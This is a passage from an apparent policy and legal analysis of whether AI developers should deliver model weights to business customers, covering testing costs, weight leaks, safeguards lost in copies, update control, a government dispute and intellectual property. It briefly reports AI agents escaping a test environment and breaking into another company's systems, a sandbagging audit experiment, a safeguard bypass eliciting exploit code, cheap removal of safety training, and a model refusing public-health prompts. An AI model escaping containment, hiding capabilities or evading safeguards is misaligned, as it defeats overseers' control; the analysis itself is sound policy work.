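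Renting is thus cheaper for the same model, but a cheap hosted model can cost less than either. One round of testing adds little to the cost of running the product. At Opus 5 prices, the company in the earlier example pays $300,000 a year to process real applications, and a $10,000 round would add 3%. But Engler was concerned with routine testing, and a full round every month would add 40%. His argument still applies to companies that use an expensive model and change their product often.

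Most rounds could be much smaller. If the tool recommends 20% of applicants for interview, 10,000 CVs per variant give a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points for the difference between two variants. With 500 CVs, the margin is about 5 points. That is still enough to notice a 12-point difference, and at Opus 5 prices the test costs $500. (These are 95% margins that treat the variants as separate samples. Comparing each CV with its own variants usually narrows them.)

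An API customer also has to test again when the provider retires a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models. It set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, giving that version a life of 16 months. Customers can afford one forced round of testing every year or so. Designing the test, checking the variants and investigating odd results probably costs more than the tokens, and having a copy of the weights doesn't reduce that work. If token charges keep developers from testing, the free test requests that Engler later suggested would solve the problem.

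### Whether downstream developers test

Nobody seems to have surveyed companies that build high-risk products on delivered weights about their testing. The closest evidence concerns employers that use automated hiring tools and people who publish models on Hugging Face.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law or never tested, because the law lets employers judge for themselves whether their tool is covered. Employers also usually buy these tools rather than build them. Still, very few employers had posted an audit, even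 though it only requires comparing selection rates between groups and needs no access to weights.

Publishers on Hugging Face often have everything they need for deeper tests, since many have fine-tuned an open model on their own machines. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed the descriptions of about 32,000 models there. Publishers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those they most often left out. Having the weights doesn't lead people to test a model and report the results, though many of these publishers are students or hobbyists with no customers to answer to, and a company under contract may well do better.

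Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone intending it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of their harmful test requests before the training and about 16% afterwards. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, the rate rose from 5.5% to about 32%.

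Both models are old, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The accident can happen with either form of access, but after a transfer, only the company that did the fine-tuning can notice it, and that company may not be looking. The CV-screening company would probably check whether its fine-tuned model agrees with its recruiters' marks, but that check wouldn't test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Losing those refusals may do little harm in a tool that only reads CVs and returns scores, but it becomes serious if the company later uses the same model in a chatbot for applicants.

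Fine-tuning can also bias a hiring tool more directly. If the recruiters who marked the 20,000 old applications favoured certain universities or penalised career breaks, the model will learn to do the same. The company should therefore repeat its bias tests after every round of fine-tuning, whether the model runs on the company's servers or the original developer's.

Lack of skilled staff is becoming a weaker excuse for not testing. In Liu and Yang's second experiment, a typical audit by the AI auditor Astra took 16 minutes. Many of its findings failed, so someone still has to check them, but that takes less expertise than designing the audit. Even with an AI auditor, a company needs a reason to begin testing, such as a legal duty or a demanding customer, and neither of those depends on who has the weights.

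### If only independent auditors had the weights

An original developer could give auditors full access and downstream developers only an API. The auditors could then search with gradients, read activations and fine-tune, probably with more skill than a recruitment-software company has. One audit could also serve many customers. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had up to 240 person-hours for five models. At €150 an hour, that comes to €36,000, or €120 each for 300 companies that build on the same model. However, those auditors misjudged three of the five models.

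The companies would lose the ability to make repairs inside the model. Karvonen and Marks' correction operates every time the model reads a CV, so only whoever runs the model can apply it. An auditor could recommend it, but the company would then depend on the original developer to apply it.

They would also lose the chance to investigate problems themselves. If the CV-screening company changed its instruction in March and scores for older applicants dropped, it could not find the cause in an audit from January. An auditor who examined only the underlying model would miss a fault in the instruction or the company's own software. A joint audit of the finished product would help, but the company would have to arrange one after each important change.

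How much auditors can do depends on the access they receive. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of the most capable models often get only black-box access and have days rather than weeks to test. Two organisations had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose a top level of access that includes activations, gradients, fine-tuning and comprehensive information about the model. They are concerned with dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Developers have more reason to invite outsiders to test for these than for bias in a customer's hiring tool.

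In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. An auditor working for a recruitment-software company would have less leverage than these researchers did. If only auditors can use the weights, and the original developer doesn't have to admit them on better terms, nobody outside the original developer might be able to run the deeper tests.

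## Who controls a model after delivery: leaks, safeguards and updates

Once the CV-screening company has an ordinary copy of the model, it decides who can access the files, how to alter them and when to install a newer version. With an API, the original developer makes these decisions and can change or withdraw a model that the company has just finished testing.

### Two leaks from limited sharing

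In February 2023, Meta tried to share LLaMA, a language model in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, with researchers only. It individually approved applicants from research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to accept a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that Meta made the offer on 24 February and that the model was on 4chan a week later.

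The files spread quickly from there. CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that someone asked Meta to add the download link to its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but people were also sharing the files over BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to delete. The person responsible had apparently left a personal identifying code in the files, according to Analytics India Magazine, yet Meta took no visible action over the next few days.

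Chris Meserole, an AI policy expert at Brookings, told CyberScoop that the leak had left Meta "in the worst place of all", with the model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. A leak gives the public less benefit than a deliberate open release, because companies and universities that respect the licence avoid the leaked files, while people with bad intentions have the same access either way.

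In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive that the company should have known LLaMA would spread (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own servers. They accepted that full access allows research that is harder with closed systems. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya et al., 2023) also called the LLaMA leak predictable and argued for judging a restricted release by its likely effects rather than the developer's stated intentions.

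Vetting did not reliably prevent misuse, even among people with permission. Alfredo Ortega, a LLaMA user, built a chatbot that other people prompted to produce hate speech, and he said the download behind it was legitimate. But LLaMA is an imperfect guide to private transfers, because the researchers had paid nothing for the files and had no product that depended on good relations with Meta.

The closest known case to a private transfer is the leak of a Mistral model. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People suspected it was Mistral's because it used the same conversation format as the company's own models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, as VentureBeat reported in *Mistral CEO confirms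 leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely so that the model could run on cheaper hardware. It also carried a watermark. Others could still use it, and someone soon produced an unquantised version. Mensch apparently didn't ask for the files to be removed, and only commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution".

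Mensch called the model old, but according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests. In some, it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold through its API. A supplier may therefore still have much to lose if last year's model leaks. Mistral's relaxed reaction suggests that it could bear the loss, or that it saw no point in trying to track down copies.

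An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its model without having to break into anything, and whoever leaked LLaMA probably did not have to either. A background check on the customer would not have prevented the Mistral leak, because the customer was presumably a respectable company. If the CV-screening company receives a model, it matters more how many of its staff can copy the files and whether the company would notice if one of them did.

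Both leaks became known because somebody published the files. A thief who sells a copy to a single buyer, or an intelligence agency that keeps one for itself, has no reason to announce it. The public cases therefore can't show how often weights leak.

A contract gives the supplier some control over its customer, but none over people who download a leaked copy, because they haven't signed it. Even an explicit prohibition can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A supplier could much more easily sue a recruitment-software company with an office and paying customers.

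### The safeguards that a copy loses

Some of the safeguards on a hosted model are in its weights and some are not. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, show how much safeguards outside the weights can matter. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations to help them defend against cyberattacks.

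Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. In addition, it searches past use for patterns of abuse. A customer that received only Fable 5's weights would get the training without the classifiers or the monitoring, so it would have something much closer to Mythos 5. Anthropic could deliver the classifiers as well, but the customer could stop running them.

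Safety training doesn't offer much protection against someone who has the weights and is determined to remove it. Toh and Jain cite one group of researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred training examples. Those experiments used models from 2023. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes far more hardware to fine-tune, but an organisation that can afford to run it can probably afford to fine-tune it too.

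The CV-screening company has no reason to remove safeguards deliberately, but fine-tuning could weaken them by accident, as Qi and colleagues showed in their experiments. Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss this kind of damage. Even a company that repeats the original developer's safety tests after fine-tuning could therefore fail to notice it.

The larger danger comes after a leak. If the leaked model is good at attacking software, the supplier has to assume that at least some people who download it will be able to use that ability without restriction.

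Safeguards outside the weights can reduce the customer's control over its data. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If the CV-screening company used Fable 5, the supplier would keep its applicants' CVs for a month.

### Training a model to resist tampering

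A supplier would worry less about copies if fine-tuning could not undo the model's safeguards. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes two early approaches to this problem. Henderson and colleagues showed in a proof of concept that a developer could make fine-tuning a model for a chosen harmful task as hard as training a new model from scratch. The other approach, machine unlearning, tries to remove dangerous information from a model that has already learned it.

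In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues tested two defences of this sort and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A defence may withstand the attacks its inventors tried but fail against others, which is a serious weakness when attackers can work on the weights for years.

A more promising method is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered out text relevant to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, about 40% more than in the 20,000 old applications the CV-screening company would use to fine-tune its model. Their other abilities did not suffer. But the models could still use dangerous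 information in a prompt, so the filter would be less effective against people who already have the right documents.

Filtering works for specialised knowledge that most customers don't need. It is much harder to use against fraud or hacking, because a model that writes good letters can write a convincing scam, and the skills for repairing software overlap with those for attacking it. That limitation matters less for a private transfer than for a general-purpose product. A supplier could deliver a fairly small model that has never learned much virology or advanced programming but would probably rank job applicants just as well.

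By September 2026, safeguards added after the main training still had a poor reputation. Toh and Jain propose that regulators check whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning before deciding how widely to allow access to it. A supplier considering a private transfer could run the same check before signing the contract.

### Repairs and changes that nobody asked for

A company that hosts a model can repair it for all users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The withdrawal began on 28 April, three days after the release, and took about a day. If OpenAI had delivered the update as files to thousands of companies, each of them would have had to learn of the fault and reinstall the old version.

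Hosting is also why the fault reached so many people so quickly. A company with its own copy could have tested the new version on its product first and kept the old one if it didn't like the results.

Customers of hosted models have complained about unannounced changes for years. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They initially reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither was really working out the answer. When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions.

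They had also reported that much less of GPT-4's code would run directly. This was mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which a person would have ignored.

The critics were right that these results did not show GPT-4 getting less capable, but a change in behaviour can damage a product as much as a loss of ability. If the CV-screening company's software is written to read a plain number and the model starts adding a polite sentence before it, the software may fail on every applicant. Providers now usually let API customers choose a dated version of a model, which prevents most of these surprises until the provider retires that version. The provider can still cause some by changing the filters around the model.

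### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, another article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, this was the first time a company had suspended general access to a model because of government intervention.

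The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The danger seems to have been small. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an outside expert, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, agreed. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no risk that other public models didn't already pose, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

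Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model would no longer answer basic biology questions. Anthropic could repair Fable 5 without customers having to install anything, but they could not opt out of the side effects.

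Suppose the CV-screening company had switched its tool to Fable 5 on the day of its release. At 10 million applications a year, about 520,000 would have arrived during the 19 days. The company could have moved to another Anthropic model, because the directive did not affect those. But it would have had to either repeat its bias tests first or rank people with an untested tool.

Less obviously, the return could have left the company comparing applicants on two different scales. A security specialist's CV might describe breaking into clients' networks to test their defences. If the classifier wrongly flagged this as a dangerous request, Opus 4.8 would score that CV while Fable 5 scored the others. The company could detect the switch from the notices if its software recorded them.

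With its own copy, the company could have kept working, though it is less clear that this would have been legal. An American company might have had to keep its foreign employees away from the model, and Anthropic probably could not have delivered new copies abroad while the order was in force. A copy already in Europe would have kept running whatever the US government decided. In this case, that would have spared a customer a pointless interruption. But if the bypass had given attackers a serious new ability, the copy would have stayed in use without the new classifier, and the order would not have stopped anyone who had stolen the model.

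OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem that month. At the Trump administration's request, it first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to roughly 20 customers the government had approved. Customers of hosted models therefore have to consider what a government may require of their supplier, as well as what the supplier may do.

### Updating a copy

A supplier can also repair delivered models by sending every customer corrected weights, which the customer then has to install. If the CV-screening company has fine-tuned its copy with LoRA, the changes it trained were made for the old weights and may work badly with the new ones, so it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and then its bias tests. Under the EU's transition rules, a significant change to the tool could also end its exemption from the duties for high-risk systems. The company therefore has several reasons to postpone an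 update, particularly one that fixes a risk to other people but doesn't improve its own product.

A contract could require customers to install important updates by a deadline, but the two sides would need to agree in advance on what counts as important. Anthropic is drafting a possible scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass of a model's safeguards on four questions:

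- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can others find out about it?

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question, since other models could do the same. A supply contract could, for example, give the customer three days to install an update against a severe bypass and six months for a minor one. The same scale could limit when a host could change a dated version. The host would act immediately if a bypass was severe, and otherwise give notice and let its customers test the change.

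The supplier of an ordinary copy would still have to take the customer's word that it had installed the update. The supplier could ask for an audit, or refuse to sell the customer newer models until it complied.

### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's influence

The US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, has argued that an AI supplier can have too much control over a model in its customer's systems. Since March 2025, it had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, and in early March 2026 the Department formally designated the company a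 supply chain risk.

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about this under different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's original risk assessment had relied on Anthropic having secret access to its model after deployment, but by the time of the ruling it was undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

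The court's description of Claude Gov is useful here because the arrangement falls between a hosted model and a delivered copy. The Department's systems record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The restrictions on use are in the contract alone. Anthropic's lawyer also argued that the company had no capacity to alter the model without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Put next to the other two arrangements, it looks like this:

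| Supplier's means of influence | Model on the supplier's servers | Claude Gov | Ordinary delivered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the customer retrains the model |
| Monitoring and blocking | Yes | No | No |
| Later changes to the model | At any time | With the military's permission | If the customer installs them |
| Rules on use | Contract and technical enforcement | Contract only | Contract only |

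The federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld a second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied largely on the first row. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, and these had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

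In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The California court found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve the problem. If the agency had held its own copy of the model, it could have tried to train the refusals away itself. Safeguards that are easy to remove would have been convenient for a public health laboratory, although they are dangerous when a criminal has the model.

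CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It objects that the majority read "manipulate" and "deny" in the statute without requiring bad intent, so a supplier can count as a risk for openly enforcing its contract. Judge Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was concerned with hostile actors who use deception. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

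The ruling concerns government purchasing, so it would affect the CV-screening company only if the company sold its tool to the Department or one of its contractors. But the majority's worry applies to any customer that depends on a model it didn't train. Installing the model on its own machines protects the customer from remote shutdown and surprise updates, but the customer still gets whatever the supplier trained into the weights.

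At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government also feared that the software might contain restrictions it didn't know about. A copy of the weights would let it search for these, but the search might fail, as it often did for the auditors in the sandbagging experiment. A customer that distrusts its supplier can refuse new versions, but its model will then fall further behind newer ones each year.

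### Models that are hard to remove

A customer can depend heavily on a model that the supplier does not control. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models with downloadable weights a security risk and said that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They wanted to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

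Anthropic switched off Fable 5, but neither the developer nor the US government can switch off a model that companies have downloaded. To end its use, the government would have to find every company that uses the model and persuade or compel each one to replace it. A company that has fine-tuned the model, written hundreds of instructions for it and tested its products with it would have to do much of that work again with another model. Some companies may not know that software they bought contains the model.

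A privately delivered model would be easier to remove than a publicly released one, because the supplier would know which companies had received it. The supplier could warn all of them about a dangerous fault, and the contract could oblige them to delete the files. The supplier would still depend on each customer to find every copy, including backups and forgotten fine-tuned versions.

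## Intellectual property in model weights

A supplier needs a legal right to require a customer to delete a model or a stranger to stop using a stolen copy. Developers usually claim the weights as their intellectual property, but that term covers several separate rights, most of which apply poorly to a file of numbers. Trade secret protection fits best, and it can continue after a careful private transfer but seldom after a public leak.

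Ownership does not prevent a voluntary transfer, because a developer can license its secrets at a price it accepts. Ownership matters when a customer goes beyond what the developer allowed, when someone steals the model, or when a law would force the developer to hand it over.

### The rights that might cover a file of weights

| Right | Does it cover the weights? | After a confidential transfer | After a public leak |
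|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Probably not in the US, doubtful elsewhere | Any copyright continues | Any copyright continues and binds strangers |
| Trade secret | Yes, while they are secret | Continues if the customer must keep the secret | Usually ends once the file is easy to get |
| EU database right | Probably not | Any right continues | Any right continues and binds strangers |
| Patent | Perhaps a method of training or running the model, rarely the file | Continues | Continues against anyone who uses the method |
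| Contract | Whatever the two sides agree | Binds the customer | Doesn't bind strangers |

American copyright protects original works by human authors. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that weights probably don't qualify. People choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights only make a computer turn inputs into outputs.

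In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. This left in place the Copyright Office's refusal to register purely AI-generated works. The case was about a picture, so it supports the argument about weights only by analogy.

Courts protect object code, the zeros and ones of an ordinary program, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code because a compiler produces object code from text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also reject the idea that weights are a protected compilation of the training data. Developers seldom own that data, and gathering everything a program can scrape from the internet takes little creativity. The software that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but a customer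 can usually run the weights with a different program.

The position outside the US is less certain. EU law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which raises much the same doubt about weights, since a training process sets them. British law, unusually, gives the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. A developer could try to rely on that rule, but it would still have to show that its weights were original, and in 2024 the British government consulted on abolishing the rule.

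The EU's database right protects investment instead of creativity, but it fits model weights poorly. It lasts 15 years and covers substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. A database must consist of independent items that people can look up individually, and one weight among billions means nothing without the others. Training also creates the weights, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2004 case about British horse-racing lists that money spent creating data doesn't count. The right belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so most leading developers could not claim it for themselves.

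A patent could cover a new way of training or running a model. But European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs as such, and *Trade Secrets In The AI Era* (Maienza, 2025), an article from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that AI patents may run into this exclusion. An applicant also has to publish how the invention works. After a leak, a patent helps the developer because anyone who uses the patented method infringes it, however they got the weights, but it doesn't cover running the same weights with an older method.

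### Trade secrecy and what ends it

Maienza lists weights among the AI assets best suited to trade secret protection, which needs no registration and can last indefinitely. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who work in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law sets similar conditions.

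A trade secret can be known to more than one company. Manufacturers have long shared recipes and designs with suppliers who promise to keep them confidential, and this doesn't make the information generally known. Likewise, the developer keeps its secret if the CV-screening company receives the weights under a duty of confidence, because the developer's rivals still can't get them.

The developer still has to show that it took reasonable care to keep the weights secret. A single contract clause may not be enough for a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer could also require the company to name the employees who may copy the file, log each copy, report any loss within a day and delete everything when the licence ends. Maienza recommends terms that ban reconstructing the model, limit its use and give the developer a right to monitor. A developer that sent weights to hundreds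 of customers and never checked on them would have trouble convincing a court that it had tried to keep the weights secret.

All the customers hold the same secret, so one customer's carelessness can end it for everyone. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year of letting the file become public, independently of the others. With n customers over t years, the probability that the secret survives is

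P = 0.99^(n × t)

This gives 55% for 20 customers over three years, and about 0.01% for 300. The 1% is invented, and a developer could reduce the risk by choosing its customers well. But a law requiring it to deliver to every high-risk customer would take away much of that choice. Even if no single delivery legally ended the trade secret, the deliveries together could make its loss almost certain.

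Whether leaked weights keep their trade secret protection depends on how far the file has spread. If an employee of the CV-screening company sends it to one rival developer, the weights are still secret. The rival is not allowed to use them if it knows, or ought to know, that they were stolen, and a court can order it to delete them. If anyone can download the file from BitTorrent, the weights are probably no longer a trade secret.

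A trade secret can lose its protection once it spreads widely. In 2004, a California appeals court reversed an order that had stopped a man from posting code for unlocking DVDs, because the code had probably spread too widely to be a secret by the time of the order. LLaMA and the leaked Mistral model spread in much the same way. A developer could still claim damages from whoever broke the duty of confidence, but an employee couldn't pay what a leading model is worth, and a small recruitment-software company could hardly do so either.

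The developer's data, training methods and safety tests are separate secrets, which a leak of the weights doesn't reveal unless somebody can work them out from the weights themselves.

Trade secret law also allows a rival to train an equally good model independently, and a buyer to take apart a product and study it. In the EU, a valid contract can prohibit this study. Model developers will want such a clause, but a complete ban on analysing the weights would defeat the purpose of delivering them. A better clause would let the CV-screening company run any test it liked on its own product but forbid it from using the results to build a competing model.

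Trade secrecy does not always prevail over other people's rights, either. Maienza reports that in a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the criteria behind such a decision even if they are trade secrets. The explanation must be intelligible to the person affected, and the court added that a complex formula would not be. A copy of the weights would therefore not help a rejected job applicant. But the CV-screening company has to understand its tool well enough to explain a rejection, which gives it a good reason to ask the developer for deeper access.

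### Licence terms without a property right

A licence normally permits something that the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody has copyright in the weights and they are no longer secret, there may be nothing to forbid, in which case the "licence" is just a contract. Henderson and Lemley conclude from this that developers and policymakers rely too much on terms of use. When they wrote, developers had suspended the accounts of people who broke their terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

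Meta's takedown notices after the LLaMA leak had to rely on copyright, because a contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. If copyright doesn't protect model weights, the notices had little legal basis, although websites usually find it easier to comply with a notice than to contest it.

Henderson and Lemley also doubt that developers can always enforce their terms against people who did agree to them. Under a doctrine called pre-emption, federal copyright law overrides state contract law when a contract recreates a right that Congress chose not to grant. The website Genius, for instance, published transcriptions of song lyrics it didn't own and sued Google for copying them in breach of its terms. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that copyright law pre-empted the claim. Other American courts follow a 1996 decision under which contracts are almost never pre-empted, so the outcome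 may depend on where the developer sues.

This argument is strong against terms that millions of users accept with a click, but much weaker against a private transfer. When the social media company X sued over copied posts, Judge William Alsup found its claims pre-empted, but he distinguished X's mass terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". The CV-screening company would negotiate and sign such a contract. It would also promise to pay, which makes pre-emption less likely in most courts. The developer could also rely on trade secret law for as long as the weights stayed secret.

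In a 2015 dispute between the airline Ryanair and a price-comparison website, the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right could restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. The user protections in the EU's database law did not apply, because the database fell outside that law. By the same reasoning, a developer with no property right in its weights could still restrict their use by contract.

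Some clauses in the contract would still be easier to enforce than others. A court would almost certainly enforce the fee and the duty of confidence. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful use have a better chance than bans on competition, because they protect the public rather than just control copying. They cite a case in which a software licence forbade the customer to develop a competing product for 99 years, and the court refused to enforce the copyright at all. A developer that restricts rival models would be wise to keep the restriction narrow and time-limited.

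American laws against hacking would probably give the developer little help. A customer that strips the safeguards from a delivered model breaks its contract, but Henderson and Lemley argue that it does not commit computer fraud, because it already has lawful access to the whole file. The US Copyright Office also takes the view that getting around a model's safeguards doesn't violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The Act might not even prohibit breaking the encryption on a copy of the weights, if the encrypted file contains nothing protected by copyright.

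The contract also has to settle who owns what the customer adds. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes how companies use contracts to allocate what AI systems learn through training, fine-tuning and feedback, which property law doesn't clearly assign to anyone. If the CV-screening company fine-tunes the model on its 20,000 old applications, it will want to keep the result, but the developer will want the whole file deleted when the licence ends. LoRA allows a compromise because it stores the correction in a small separate file. The company can keep that file, although it is of little use without the original model.

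Henderson and Lemley don't regret that many public terms are weak, because they worry that enforceable terms would restrict competition and discourage honest research. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit, and they accept that developers would have fewer ways to prevent misuse. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further and discuss penalties for companies that include many unenforceable terms. A private licence for a high-risk product needs some of the restrictions that these critics dislike in mass contracts, above all the ban on passing the model to anyone else.

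### Other people's works inside the weights

Other people's rights in a model may also prevent its developer from transferring it freely. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. A model can reproduce a song's lyrics even though the file of weights contains no readable copy of them, because the weights can make each correct next word very probable.

The chance that a model reproduces a 100-token text exactly is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token. That chance is below one in 10^30 if each probability is 50%, but 37% if each is 99%. In the Munich case against OpenAI, the probabilities for the memorised text were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics Memorised By ChatGPT*.

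GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors, as Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) explains. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a reproduction of them. OpenAI relied on the copyright exception for text and data mining. The court said that the exception covers copies needed for analysis, and that a copy that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis.

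A week earlier, the High Court in London had appeared to reach the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, could not prove that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK, which left a claim that the company had brought an illegal copy into the country. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that Stability AI had imported or dealt in the model, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that the company knew or had reason to believe this. The judge accepted that something intangible can be an article, but found that the weights stored none of Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision* (2025) explains that using illegal copies to make a thing does not turn that thing into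 an illegal copy.

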